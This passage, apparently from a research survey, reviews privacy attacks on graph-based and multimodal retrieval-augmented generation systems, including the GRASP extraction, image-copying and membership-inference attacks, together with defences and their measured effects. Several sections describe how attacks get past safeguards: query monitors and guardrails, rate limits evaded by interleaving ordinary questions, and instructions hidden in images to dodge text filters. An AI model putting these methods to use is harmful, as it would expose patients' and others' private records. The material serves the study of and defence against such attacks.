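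### What the attack recovered

Song and colleagues used 50 target entities from each of two graphs, one built from 5,000 Enron emails and the other from 5,000 medical dialogues. They allowed ten queries per entity and kept the protective prompt in place. A relation counted as correct only if both entities, the relation type and the direction matched the graph. They also adapted two attacks on text stores, Worm and RAG-Thief, by rewriting the base requests to ask for relations in a fixed format. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

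| Attack and data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, Enron | 65.6 | 71.2 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| GRASP, medical | 51.4 | 63.1 | 82.4 | 74.9 |
| Adapted Worm, Enron | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 49.6 |
| Adapted RAG-Thief, Enron | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.2 |

The gap between GRASP and the adapted attacks is probably a little smaller than it appears in the table. GRASP's F1 scores match those calculated from its average precision and recall, but the adapted attacks' F1 scores are lower than the same calculation gives. Calculated this way, Worm's F1 would be 41.6 with GPT-4o-mini and 54.0 with Qwen3. GRASP would still lead comfortably, and the adapted attacks would still fail against GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

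The two adapted attacks scored zero on Enron with GPT-5-mini, but this model carried out GRASP's task more accurately than GPT-4o-mini did. Song and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make this kind of attack more precise. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show how newer models would respond.

The scores apply only to one entity's direct links, and the attacker must already know that entity's name, which is realistic for someone curious about a particular patient. On the medical data, GRASP recovered every relation of one patient, including a diagnosis of kidney stones, the treating doctor and the prescribed drugs. Reconstructing a whole graph is harder. When the attack continued from the neighbours it had found, F1 fell to 52.5 for relations two steps away and 33.8 for three, because it sometimes followed a false neighbour.

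An attacker who doesn't know any entity names can first ask the system to list them. With 29 such queries, Song and colleagues collected 779 names, of which 700 were real, and GRASP reached an F1 of 54.9 on them. GRASP also worked on a graph built from more than 50,000 documents, though less well, scoring 52.7 with GPT-4o-mini and 70.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Even on the smaller graph, retrieval limited what any attack could reach. The system passed ten relations to the model per query. With GPT-4o-mini, GRASP recovered 66.4 per cent of an entity's relations on average, but only 54.1 per cent of the 634 relations across all targets. The difference suggests that it did worse on entities with many relations, which count for more in the combined figure. Every attack missed the same 191 relations, most of which the retriever rarely returned.

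### Summaries, thresholds and output limits

The protective prompt had almost no effect on GRASP, whose F1 on Enron with GPT-4o-mini was 66.1 without it and 65.6 with it. Song and colleagues then added other defences. To measure whether these made the system less useful, they asked 200 ordinary questions about the stored emails and gave each answer a usefulness score, which is higher when the answer's wording is closer to that of a reference answer.

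| Defence | GRASP's F1: GPT-4o-mini / Qwen3 | Usefulness: GPT-4o-mini / Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 75.4 | 28.7 / 26.9 |
| Protective prompt | 65.6 / 73.3 | 27.5 / 28.0 |
| Instruction to paraphrase | 63.8 / 71.6 | 28.6 / 26.0 |
| Instruction to quote only relevant parts | 66.1 / 71.4 | 30.4 / 28.7 |
| Protective prompt and instruction to reject extraction | 60.1 / 70.9 | 27.8 / 27.4 |
| Protective prompt and shared identifiers | 47.0 / 58.4 | 27.7 / 28.3 |
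| Protective prompt and decoys | 14.5 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 28.0 |
| Protective prompt, decoys and shared identifiers | 16.8 / 15.5 | 27.7 / 27.2 |
| All of these plus the instruction to reject | 17.9 / 14.8 | 27.7 / 27.4 |

Small differences in usefulness mean little here. Some defences appear to improve the answers, but this is more likely to be noise than a real benefit.

Summarisation condenses the retrieved material so that less of it can leak. The model either writes a new summary or selects the relevant passages. Liu and colleagues added this as a step between retrieval and the final answer. On medical data, it reduced leakage from untargeted queries, and new summaries worked better than selected passages. But it failed to protect the information that targeted queries asked for, and sometimes increased leakage of related entities. The summariser keeps what is relevant to the question, so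 if someone asks about a patient, her diagnosis stays in the summary even though the ward list is removed.

Song and colleagues added the summarising instruction to the system prompt instead of running a separate step, and GRASP's score hardly changed. The same model received both the attacker's request and the instruction to summarise. A separate summariser that never sees the attacker's formatting demands might do better, but it would require another model call for every question.

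A similarity threshold works earlier, by discarding retrieved items whose cosine similarity to the query is too low. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold on the medical graph, fewer extractions succeeded, but answers to 100 ordinary questions also got worse. At 0.8, the retriever returned almost nothing for most queries, so the model had to answer from its training alone.

Song and colleagues chose a threshold that reduced usefulness by less than 7 per cent and lowered GRASP's F1 from 66.1 to 42.9. The defence can't do much more against a targeted attack, because a query about Keller is similar to Keller's record and a doctor's legitimate question would retrieve the same material.

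They also tried replacing names, email addresses, usernames and account names with labels before the model saw them. This lowered F1 to 40.5 at a similar cost. However, it didn't remove other private facts, and a doctor who asks about Keller needs an answer that identifies Keller.

When Gu and colleagues lowered the output limit from 200 to 100 tokens per reply, their attack recovered noticeably less from large graphs, where one entity may have dozens of neighbours. The lower limit gave small graphs little protection because a short reply could still list everything connected to an entity. It also truncated answers for ordinary users, and an attacker could ask for the rest in follow-up questions. GRASP's queries already target relations missing from earlier replies, so a limit would probably increase the number of queries it needs without stopping it.

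Privacy-aware decoding, another defence, adds random noise to the scores the model uses to pick each token, especially where the model seems likely to leak retrieved text. With Qwen3, a moderate amount of noise reduced GRASP's F1 by about 7 per cent, from 75.4 to 70.0, but reduced usefulness by about 14 per cent, from 26.9 to 23.2. The method also needs access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

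### Monitoring the queries

A monitor checks each query before retrieval and blocks those that look like extraction attempts. Song and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate older attack requests from ordinary questions. It classified all of its validation data correctly but blocked only 25.9 per cent of GRASP's queries, and GRASP still reached an F1 of 48.2. The validation result shows that the older attacks were easy to recognise, but recognising them helps little against requests in a different style.

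GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge of intent, did no better: it blocked 19.4 per cent of queries, and F1 was 51.8. OpenAI's moderation service blocked none, because the queries contain no violent or otherwise harmful language. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which Song and colleagues configured with examples of graph extraction, blocked 61.3 per cent. F1 was still 47.1, even though Song and colleagues had removed part of the request to avoid one of the Guardrails filters.

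Blocking most queries achieves little because GRASP needs only a few per entity. In a separate test without monitoring, three queries per entity gave an F1 of 63.2, compared with 65.6 for ten. If a monitor blocks six queries out of ten at random, four still get through. To prevent extraction, the monitor would have to block nearly all of them or suspend the account after the first few.

Suspending accounts would make false alarms more harmful. A hospital doctor may have good reason to request a structured list of a patient's drugs, and the results don't show how often the monitors would block such requests in practice.

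Limits on the rate and similarity of queries hardly affected the attack, which kept an F1 of 65.2. Song and colleagues stayed below ten queries a minute and mixed in ordinary questions so that consecutive queries looked different. Gu and colleagues propose monitoring whole sequences of queries for movement from neighbour to neighbour, but didn't test this. Such monitoring might detect someone copying a large part of a graph, but it would be less useful against a person who asks only three questions about Keller.

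### Shared identifiers and decoys

Song and colleagues achieved much larger reductions by changing the table that the model reads. One defence, ID alignment, gives every retrieved relation the same identifier. GRASP relies on distinct identifiers to keep records apart, so the model starts mixing records again. F1 fell to 47.0 with GPT-4o-mini and 58.4 with Qwen3. A normal question about Keller's doctor doesn't depend on the identifiers, so usefulness stays about the same.

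An attacker who noticed the repeated number might separate the records another way, such as by their order in the table. The defence targets one technique, so its results may not apply to attacks that use another.

The decoy defence adds two columns of false entity names next to the real ones. In the toy store, the row "Keller takes prednisone" might also contain "Lind" and "Ward 4". The decoy columns' headings resemble the targets of an extraction request, and the system prompt includes an instruction to ignore these columns when answering questions. Extraction requests therefore tend to return the false names, while legitimate questions still return the real ones.

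With decoys, F1 dropped to 14.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 27.4 for Qwen3. Without any protective prompt, the decoys also reduced scores for four older requests by 85.3 per cent on average. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the decoys and tried to avoid them.

The lowest F1 score for Qwen3, 14.8, came from combining decoys, shared identifiers, the protective prompt and the instruction to reject extraction. Precision was 8.6 per cent and recall was 51.5 per cent, so the attacker still received about half of the true relations, along with ten or eleven false ones for each true one. For a patient with three relations, the attacker would receive roughly 18 claims, of which one or two were true.

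Such a list is almost useless to a competitor who wants to copy the graph, but it may still help an employer who already suspects that Keller has sarcoidosis and only wants confirmation, or someone who can check a few claims elsewhere. The same defences hid considerably more when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, with the full combination lowering recall to 24.5 per cent.

Decoys also introduce a risk that the usefulness score could miss. If the model occasionally ignored the instruction and used a decoy in a legitimate answer, a doctor might read that Lind takes prednisone. Such a mistake would be serious in a hospital, but one wrong name changes an answer's wording only slightly, and a test with 200 questions may not contain an example.

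### Making a stolen graph useless

The defences described so far apply to someone who queries the system. An intruder or employee might instead copy the whole graph and run it on a private computer, where the operator's prompts and monitors have no effect. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (January 2026) proposed adding false entries to the graph in advance, so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. A poisoning attacker also adds false entries, but here the owner keeps a secret key for removing them.

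Their system, AURA, first looks for the smallest set of entities that touches every relation, known as a minimum vertex cover. In the toy graph, Keller, prednisone and Lind form such a set. Keller covers the links to sarcoidosis, prednisone and Dr Osei, prednisone covers its own link to sarcoidosis, and Lind covers the links to Dr Osei and Ward 4. By placing false entries around these entities, AURA can affect every relation while keeping additions to a minimum.

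AURA then creates candidates in two ways. A link-prediction model, which estimates which missing relations are plausible, proposes false links between existing entities. A language model generates new entities with believable names, and AURA gives each one the same links as a real entity. For example, a hospital graph might then contain a nonexistent steroid with all of prednisone's relations. For every entity in the cover, AURA tests the candidates on sample questions and keeps the one that changes the answers most, measured by the distance between the answers' embeddings.

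Finally, AURA attaches an encrypted flag to each entity and relation, marking it as real or false. After retrieval, the owner's system decrypts the flags and removes the false entries before the model sees them. To a thief without the key, all the flags look like meaningless text. This works only if the encryption is randomised. Otherwise all real entries would share one code and all false entries another, and the thief could sort them into two groups.

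Wang and colleagues tested four datasets with GPT-4o. Of the questions the model answered correctly with the original graph, it got 94.3 to 95.6 per cent wrong with the stolen copy. They counted a reply as wrong if it gave the false fact, listed both the false and the true fact, or refused to answer, so some of these replies still contained the truth. The owner's answers stayed the same. Total response time rose by 1 to 3 per cent on three datasets and by 14 per cent on the largest.

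A thief might try to remove the false entries from the copy. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the strongest method tested removed 19.8 per cent of them, and 82.3 per cent of the previously correct answers were still wrong afterwards. The cleaning tool was trained on the original graph, which a real thief wouldn't have. However, a thief with a reliable outside source could check entries against it, which would be easier for films than for unpublished drug research.

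AURA protects the commercial value of the graph more than the privacy of the people in it, because a stolen copy still contains Keller's real diagnosis, possibly next to a false one. AURA also doesn't stop an authorised user from extracting data through queries, because the owner's software removes the false entries before answering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the risk low, since only employees would have access and rate limits should catch large numbers of queries. Song and colleagues' results make it hard to accept that the risk is low for targeted theft, because GRASP uses an authorised account, needs only a few queries per entity and stayed within the rate limits they tested.

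### Permissions during graph expansion

An organisation can also restrict what each account may retrieve. In graph-based RAG, this requires more than checking whether the user may read the best match, because retrieval also follows the links from that match.

Suppose a nurse is allowed to read Lind's record and the staff directory, but not Keller's record. The nurse asks who is looking after Lind. The search picks Lind as the seed and follows links for up to three steps.

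| Step | Entities reached | Permission check on the seed only | Check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Lind | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | Dr Osei, Ward 4 | Added | Added |
| 2 | Keller | Added | Blocked |
| 3 | sarcoidosis, prednisone | Added | Not reached |

If the system checks only the seed, Keller's diagnosis enters the model's prompt even though the nurse asked a proper question about a permitted patient. If the seed is Dr Osei, whose name anyone can find in the staff directory, retrieval can reach the diagnosis in two steps. The nurse doesn't need to trick the model, and a monitor that checks for suspicious wording would not flag the question.

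Filtering the results only at the end isn't enough either. It would remove Keller and her relations but could leave sarcoidosis, prednisone and the relation between them, since these are general medical facts that all staff may read. The nurse would then receive information about sarcoidosis in reply to a question about Lind, and could infer that another of Dr Osei's patients has the disease or wrongly conclude that Lind does.

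The system therefore has to check permissions each time it follows a link. If Sᵢ is the set of entities reached after i steps, the rule is:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∪ {v : a relation e connects some u in Sᵢ to v, and the user may read both e and v}

A relation needs its own permission because it can be sensitive even when both entities it connects are harmless. A porter may be allowed to know that Keller is in the hospital and that sarcoidosis is a disease, but not that Keller has sarcoidosis. When an agent walks through a graph, the program that returns an entity's neighbours also has to remove forbidden ones before the model reads them, because the model uses what it reads to choose the next step.

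Even this rule fails if the text attached to a permitted entity comes from forbidden documents, as can happen with community reports. In Microsoft GraphRAG, the merged summary about Dr Osei might mention that she treats Keller for sarcoidosis. The operator could show a summary only to users who may read every document behind it, but then few people could read the summary about a busy doctor. Separate summaries for different groups of staff would keep more information available, but would require more storage and more model calls whenever the notes change.

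In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify *Retrieval Pivot* as mainly a defence study with a secondary contribution on extracting private knowledge, and cite AC-RAG as an example of detailed permissions for retrieved material.

Permissions have an advantage over protective prompts because ordinary software can enforce them before the model receives anything. No rewording of the query can make the model reveal a record that isn't in its prompt. But GRASP's attacker is an authorised user or someone with a stolen password, and permissions don't stop that person from extracting anything the account is allowed to read. A nurse on Ward 4 could still collect the relations of every patient on the ward, and a consultant with access to the whole hospital could collect far more.

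## Query experiments that reveal images, captions and membership

A store of images can leak in four ways. If an outsider asks about scan A, the X-ray of Keller's chest, the system might return a near-copy of the picture or describe it in words. It might repeat the caption the hospital stored with the scan, which could contain Keller's name and diagnosis. Or it might only confirm that the scan is in the store, and the outsider would then know that Keller was a patient there.

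An attacker who wants copies or descriptions of images can start with nothing, like the attackers who explored hidden graphs, but membership inference requires the attacker to already have an image. For example, only someone who had a copy of Keller's X-ray, such as a photograph of it, could use this attack.

### Near-copies of stored images

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues sent 500 text queries to each of several systems they had built. Each query consisted of a random snippet of web text followed by an instruction to reproduce the retrieved item, a design that Liu and colleagues later used on graphs. The retriever passed one stored item per query to the model. One store held 79,789 radiology images with captions, another held 1,539 handwriting samples, and a third held 10,539 captioned images from the web. For this experiment, they used two models that can output images, Gemini 2.0 Flash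 and the open model Lumina-mGPT.

They used three tests to decide whether an output was a copy. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), which compares the images pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixel values, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the values at the same position in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 255. An output passed if its error was below 90.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts this error to decibels, with higher values for closer copies:

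PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If the error is 65, the fraction is 65,025 / 65, or about 1,000. Its logarithm is 3, so the PSNR is about 30 dB, the threshold for this test. A typical pixel is then off by about 8 levels out of 255. The MSE threshold of 90 corresponds to 28.6 dB, so it is more lenient. Since both tests measure the same error, they don't confirm each other independently.

Pixel comparisons fail when the model shifts or crops the picture, because the pixels no longer line up. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) avoids this problem by finding distinctive spots such as corners, describing the surroundings of each one in numbers, and looking for the same spots in the other image. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as a copy when the share of good matches was above a tenth.

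In the table, each cell gives the number of queries that produced a copy, followed by the number of different images copied.

| Store and model | MSE | PSNR | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, Gemini | 366 / 81 | 237 / 46 | 383 / 77 |
| Radiology, Lumina | 406 / 73 | 277 / 41 | 280 / 49 |
| Handwriting, Gemini | 455 / 69 | 425 / 63 | 482 / 73 |
| Handwriting, Lumina | 489 / 75 | 472 / 72 | 498 / 75 |
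| Web images, Gemini | 343 / 65 | 235 / 48 | 290 / 61 |
| Web images, Lumina | 386 / 88 | 166 / 35 | 151 / 39 |

Some of the images that SIFT counted as copies are probably not copies. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) applied the same threshold to pairs of unrelated images, and 5.2 to 12.7 per cent of them passed. At that rate, 500 queries would produce 26 to 64 false matches. The paper's procedure aligned the images first, so the rate may not apply exactly here, but it is too low to explain most of the counts in the table.

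Most queries produced a copy. However, the 500 queries retrieved only 101 different radiology images, or 0.13 per cent of the store, so the random snippets were evidently a poor way to search it. Using a different encoder, BLIP, raised the number of different images to nearly 300.

Retrieving more images per query didn't help the attack much. When Zhang and colleagues passed up to four images to the model, it usually returned only one, or a mixture of several. Gemini also rejected some prompts that contained more than one image. In the radiology store, retrieving an image also retrieved its caption. In 277 of the 500 queries, Gemini returned a near-copy of the image together with at least 80 per cent of the caption's words. These queries exposed 50 different image-caption pairs.

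Zhang and colleagues didn't test any defences, so all these rates are for unprotected systems.

### When a description is a leak

Zhang and colleagues also asked Gemini and two models that reply only in text, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, to describe the retrieved image and transcribe any text on it. On the handwriting store, Gemini reproduced at least 80 per cent of a page's words in 499 of 500 queries, Qwen in 489 and LLaVA in 361. Gemini did this for all 75 pages that the retriever found. A transcript of a prescription or a private letter is nearly as harmful as a picture of it.

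The results for web images are harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with the images' captions. Between 165 and 191 of the 500 answers contained at least 80 per cent of the caption's words. The researchers also had a language model score how likely the answer and the caption were to describe the same image. By this measure, Gemini described 73 of the 105 retrieved images well, Qwen 57 and LLaVA 55. The scoring model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models under test, and may have favoured its own style. Gemini's lead was smaller when software counted words, at 35 images to Qwen's 30 and LLaVA's 25.

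An accurate description causes a loss of privacy only if it contains something that the attacker didn't know and can connect to a person or an organisation. "A dog on a beach" fits thousands of pictures, and the attacker learns nothing about anyone from it. "A chest X-ray with swollen lymph nodes" reveals little by itself, but someone who knows that the scan is Keller's can learn of her illness from it. The scores measure only how well the description fits. The handwriting results are therefore better evidence of harm, because handwritten pages can contain names and other details that identify the writer.

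### Searching a store with blended images

Jica and colleagues designed a more systematic search in October 2026. They attacked systems that answer with an image. They assumed that the operator checks the text of each query, but not the images, for suspicious instructions. Their attacker therefore writes the instruction into the submitted picture, where the model can read it, and sends an ordinary text request alongside.

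The attacker begins with public images on the same subject as the store. Each query blends one of these with an image already extracted from the system. The encoder should place the blend roughly midway between its two sources, where the retriever may find something new.

In the toy example, suppose the attacker has already extracted scan C, at (1, 0), and owns a public wrist X-ray that the encoder places at the same point as scan B, (−0.6, 0.8). Scan C submitted unchanged would retrieve itself, and the X-ray would retrieve scan B. A blend halfway between the two pictures lies at (0.2, 0.4). Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with scan A and 0.45 with scans B and C, so the system retrieves scan A, which neither picture would retrieve alone.

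The attack also keeps a score for every extracted image. The score goes up when a blend made with that image produces something new and down when it produces a duplicate. The attacker picks images with high scores more often. Any user can compute these scores, because doing so only requires comparing the system's outputs with each other.

Jica and colleagues sent 2,500 queries to each system. An image counts as reached if the retriever fetched it at least once. The last two columns give the number of different images copied, first according to SIFT and then under a stricter test that requires more than 80 per cent of the pixels to be nearly identical.

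| Store and model | Reached | Share of store | Copied (SIFT) | Copied (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, Lumina | 999 | 1.25% | 611 | 103 |
| Radiology, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 909 | 1.14% | 593 | 264 |
| Documents, Lumina | 923 | 8.76% | 208 | 141 |
| Documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1,043 | 9.90% | 566 | 318 |
| Web images, Lumina | 748 | 5.28% | 257 | 23 |
| Web images, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 631 | 4.46% | 416 | 98 |

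For comparison, Jica and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' attack by submitting the public images one at a time, without blending or scores. This reached 263 radiology images, 187 documents and 354 web images. The new search reached 1.8 to 5.6 times as many. Jica and colleagues hadn't finished measuring copies for the simpler attack, so it is unknown whether the new search also copied more images.

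Coverage was low partly because the attack stopped after 2,500 queries. Jica and colleagues warn operators not to be reassured by the low coverage, since the model copied a large share of the images that the search reached. But the search also found fewer new images as it went on. The first 500 queries reached between 273 and 356 different images, and the last 500 added only 50 to 131. It isn't clear that a longer attack would reach most of a large store.

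The model sometimes reproduced the image the attacker submitted instead of the stored one. The submitted image may itself contain traces of an earlier copy. Excluding outputs that were closer to the submitted image than to the stored one lowered the SIFT counts by 1 to 15 per cent. The attacker has no access to the stored images, so couldn't make this correction.

With documents, Lumina often preserved the layout of a page but turned its text into illegible noise. A test based on the coarse pattern of light and dark areas still counted 603 of these pages as copies, a result that Jica and colleagues disregard. A high visual similarity score can overstate what leaked, because someone stealing invoices needs to read them.

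Putting the instruction in the image made the attack only slightly less effective. In shorter runs of 500 queries, the attack copied 585 different images across the three stores, compared with 607 when the instruction was in the text. Jica and colleagues didn't run a filter, so this doesn't show that the image would get past one. They also ran each configuration only once and assumed that the attacker knew the store's subject.

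They discuss several defences without testing them. The system could extract any text from a submitted image and check it like the rest of the query, which would probably stop this attack, but in a document assistant every legitimate image is full of text. The system could also block outputs that closely resemble a stored image, but a doctor who asks for a comparable scan wants that kind of output. Finally, it could look for blended pictures, in which traces of both source images are visible.

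### Asking whether an image is in the store

*Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (Al-Lawati and Wang, 2026) tests a very simple form of membership inference. The attacker submits an image and asks whether any retrieved image is the same picture, possibly altered. If the image is in the store, the retriever should find it, and the model only has to compare the retrieved images with the submitted one.

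The retriever selects 20 images, and a second model, the reranker, compares these more carefully and keeps five. The researchers used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four image collections. For each collection, they added a random half of the test images to the store and asked about all the test images.

On radiology images, 99.2 to 100 per cent of the "yes" answers were correct, and the attack identified 80.6 to 91.1 per cent of the stored images. The correct image was among the five retrieved in 99.5 per cent of cases, so most misses occurred because the model failed to recognise it.

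One model, InternVL3.5, produced many more false alarms on a collection with several views of the same objects. Its precision was 82.0 per cent and its recall 99.5 per cent. Because half the test images were in the store, these two figures also give the false-positive rate, the share of outside images that the test wrongly calls stored:

recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.995 × 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

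About one outside image in five therefore got a "yes". The same difficulty would arise in a hospital store with scans A and C, which both show Keller's chest. If only scan C were stored, a "yes" for scan A would count as an error in the experiment, but the attacker would still learn from it that Keller was a patient.

The attack depends on the model's ability to compare pictures. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL identified fewer than 1 per cent of the stored radiology and web images. The newer Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, identified 90.0 per cent of the radiology images and 98.7 per cent of the web images. A model that performs its normal tasks better may therefore also reveal membership more often.

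### Hiding part of the picture

Direct questions about the store are easy to forbid, but in June 2025, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025; not the Yang and colleagues who planned queries against graphs) proposed an attack in *MrM* that never mentions the store. To test whether a picture is in the store, the attacker covers one object in it and asks the system what is missing. If the original is there, the retriever will probably still find it, because most of the picture is unchanged. The model can then see the object in the intact version, whereas without the original it has to guess.

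Some covered objects are too easy to guess. If a photo shows a person riding a covered bicycle, most models would name the bicycle without any retrieval. The attacker therefore first tests the covered pictures on a separate model and keeps those whose hidden objects are hard for that model to identify.

The attacker repeats each question until the system answers correctly and counts the attempts. If each attempt has probability p of being correct, K hidden objects take K/p attempts on average, with a standard deviation of √(K(1 − p))/p. Suppose the attacker hides ten objects and expects p to be 0.5 for a stored image. The expected total is 20 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the system needs 35 attempts, which is more than three standard deviations above the expected total, the attacker concludes that the image isn't in the store.

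This calculation assumes that the image is stored unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. A significance level of 5 per cent therefore limits how many stored images the attacker misses, but it does not limit false alarms. To compare attacks, Yang and colleagues instead set the threshold so that 5 per cent of outside images would produce a false alarm, then measured how many stored images each attack found.

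The experiment used two stores of 5,000 everyday photographs, one drawn from Flickr and one from COCO. It tested eight commercial models on 500 stored images and 500 outside images per collection. In every run, a system prompt told the model not to reveal what was in its knowledge base. At the 5 per cent threshold, the attack found 58.8 to 75.0 per cent of the stored Flickr images, depending on the model, and 20.8 to 57.2 per cent of the stored COCO images. Asking the models directly found 7.9 to 36.4 per cent across both collections.

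With the Moonshot model on COCO, the direct question found 36.4 per cent of the stored images and Yang and colleagues' attack found only 26.3 per cent, although they describe their attack as consistently better. Their attack still had a higher area under the curve (AUC), at 77.9 per cent compared with 66.5 per cent for the direct question. AUC is the probability that a random stored image gets a higher score than a random outside one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

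Combining several images makes the result more reliable. When Yang and colleagues tested sets of ten images that were either all stored or all absent, the AUC was close to 100 per cent in most cases. A photographer who suspects that a company has copied an entire portfolio could use this method. The method would work less well if the company had taken only a few of the pictures.

Al-Lawati and Wang object that the method relies on carefully chosen obstructions. Everyday photographs contain objects, such as dogs and bicycles, that a detector can find and a model can name, but a chest X-ray has few such objects. Al-Lawati and Wang tested radiology images, while Yang and colleagues' two collections contain none.

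### Why high accuracy can mislead

Both groups used equal numbers of stored and outside images, which makes the results easy to compare, but an attacker may face a very different proportion. For example, if an attacker wants to know which of 10,000 scans from a leaked archive are in a clinic's system, and only 100 are, always guessing "no" would be right 99 per cent of the time but would identify none of the 100.

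The table applies some of the measured error rates to this situation.

| Test | Stored scans found | False alarms | Correct "yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 0 | 0 | none given | 99.0% |
| Direct question, radiology, Cosmos-Reason1 | 91 | 27 | 77% | 99.6% |
| Direct question, several views per object, InternVL3.5 | 100 | 2,162 | 4% | 78.4% |
| MrM, Flickr, Claude 3.5 | 75 | 495 | 13% | 94.8% |
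| MrM, COCO, GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 495 | 4% | 94.3% |

Three of the four attacks have lower accuracy than always guessing "no", even though they find scans that guessing would miss. False alarms are a more serious problem for the attacker. Even a 5 per cent false-positive rate wrongly flags 495 of 9,900 scans outside the store, several times the number of scans actually in it.

Qwen2.5-VL had a precision of 100 per cent on radiology images, but each run included only 500 outside images, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, 9,900 outside scans would produce about 59 false alarms, compared with 81 correct identifications.

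A "yes" is more reliable if the attacker already has good reason to suspect that an image is stored. An employer might have one scan and believe there is an even chance that it came from this clinic. At the MrM attack's error rates on Claude 3.5, a "yes" would be right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent in the archive example. Membership inference is therefore more dangerous for a particular person under suspicion than for a large group of strangers.

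### Recovering the caption

Once an attacker knows that an image is stored, they can ask for its caption. Al-Lawati and Wang tested this with the images they had added to the stores. In most tests on three of the four collections, the models returned the exact caption for 68 to 84 per cent of the images, but Cosmos-Reason1 did so for only 47 per cent of the web images. On the radiology collection, where captions matter most, the models returned the exact caption for 37.5 to 45.1 per cent of the images.

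The radiology figures were lower mainly because of the reranker, which in this experiment compared the submitted image with the text of each caption. Radiology captions often match their images poorly, and many scans look alike, so the reranker kept the correct entry in only 59.7 per cent of cases. When Al-Lawati and Wang removed the reranker, the models returned the exact caption for 54.0 to 78.3 per cent of the radiology images. Reranking thus gave some protection by accident, but it did so by discarding the entry that best matched the submitted image, which a doctor might also have needed.

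Putting more images in the prompt had mixed effects. When the system passed all 20 retrieved entries to the model instead of five, the correct one was always present. Qwen2.5-VL's caption recovery rose from 45.1 to 70.2 per cent, while InternVL3.5's fell from 41.0 to 33.8 per cent, presumably because that model confused the entries. Recovery also declined as the store grew to 5,000 and 10,000 images, because it then held more scans similar to the right one.

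When the correct entry was missing, the model often returned the caption of another image, so a query can leak data even when it fails to find the right caption. An attacker who submitted Keller's scan might receive Lind's diagnosis and believe it was Keller's. This would expose Lind and spread a false claim about Keller.

Al-Lawati and Wang also combined the two attacks, with the attacker asking for a caption only after a "yes" to the membership question. They report success rates of 34.7 to 36.3 per cent on radiology. These rates seem to be the share of stored images for which both steps worked, so they don't measure how many of the captions an attacker receives are wrong. Al-Lawati and Wang say that a false "yes" lowers the rate, but their numbers don't seem to reflect that. For InternVL3.5 on the collection with several views per object, 18 per cent of "yes" answers were false, yet the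 rate was 75.7 per cent, almost the same as the 76.1 per cent for caption recovery alone.

### Prompts, filters and altered images

The two groups reached different conclusions about protective system prompts. Yang and colleagues found that their prompt made the direct question much less effective but had little effect on their own attack, which only asks about a hidden object. In preliminary tests by Al-Lawati and Wang, a protective prompt didn't make any model refuse.

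The prompts were worded differently. Yang and colleagues' prompt specifically prohibited revealing membership, which the direct question asked about. Al-Lawati and Wang told the model to refuse tasks that try to infer "meta-information" about the retrieved examples. Their membership question looks like an ordinary request to compare pictures, and a model might not connect it with such an abstract rule. They also used small open models, while Yang and colleagues used commercial ones that may follow operator instructions more reliably. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

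Al-Lawati and Wang also tried five language models as filters for incoming queries, and all of them classified the membership question as safe. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 classified the request for a caption as harmful, and GPT-5.1 gave inconsistent answers. The test used only one wording of each question and no ordinary queries, so it doesn't show how often such a filter would block legitimate users.

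Changing the order of the images had a larger effect. When the system placed the user's image before the retrieved ones instead of after them, the membership attack became much less successful, especially with Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason1. Al-Lawati and Wang attribute this to the models' tendency to treat images differently depending on their position. The change adds no overhead, but an attacker might compensate by rewording the question, and it would not protect a model without this tendency.

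Operators could also alter the images before storing them. Al-Lawati and Wang cropped, blurred and rotated stored images, removed their colour, covered small areas and added noise. On the web images, the average F1 score of the membership attack ranged from 0.96 for the least effective alteration to 0.60 for rotation.

Rotation worked mainly by disrupting the model's recognition of images rather than their retrieval. In a separate test with drawings of Pokémon characters, the retrieval step found the rotated image in 91.5 per cent of cases, but Qwen2.5-VL recognised only 45.2 per cent of the stored images. InternVL3.5 recognised 83.2 per cent, so the protection depends heavily on the model.

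An attacker can also adapt to altered images. Yang and colleagues flipped, cropped and blurred stored images or removed their colour, and had the attacker submit several versions altered in the same ways. Their attack remained strong against all four changes. They didn't test quarter turns, but an attacker could easily submit an image in every orientation. Al-Lawati and Wang's attacker did not do this. A hospital that rotated its scans would also have to make sure its own system could still interpret them.

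### Membership in a graph

These error rates don't apply to graph-based RAG. Al-Lawati and Wang exclude it from their study, and both attacks begin with an image. The corresponding question for a graph is whether it contains a particular person or relation.

An extraction attack can indirectly reveal whether someone is in the graph. If GRASP, the attack by Song and colleagues, returns Keller's doctor and drug, she is probably in it. But Song and colleagues chose their 50 main targets from the graph, so their scores don't measure how often the attack would produce plausible relations for someone who isn't in it. A proper membership test would need to include people who are absent from the graph and report the false-positive rate.

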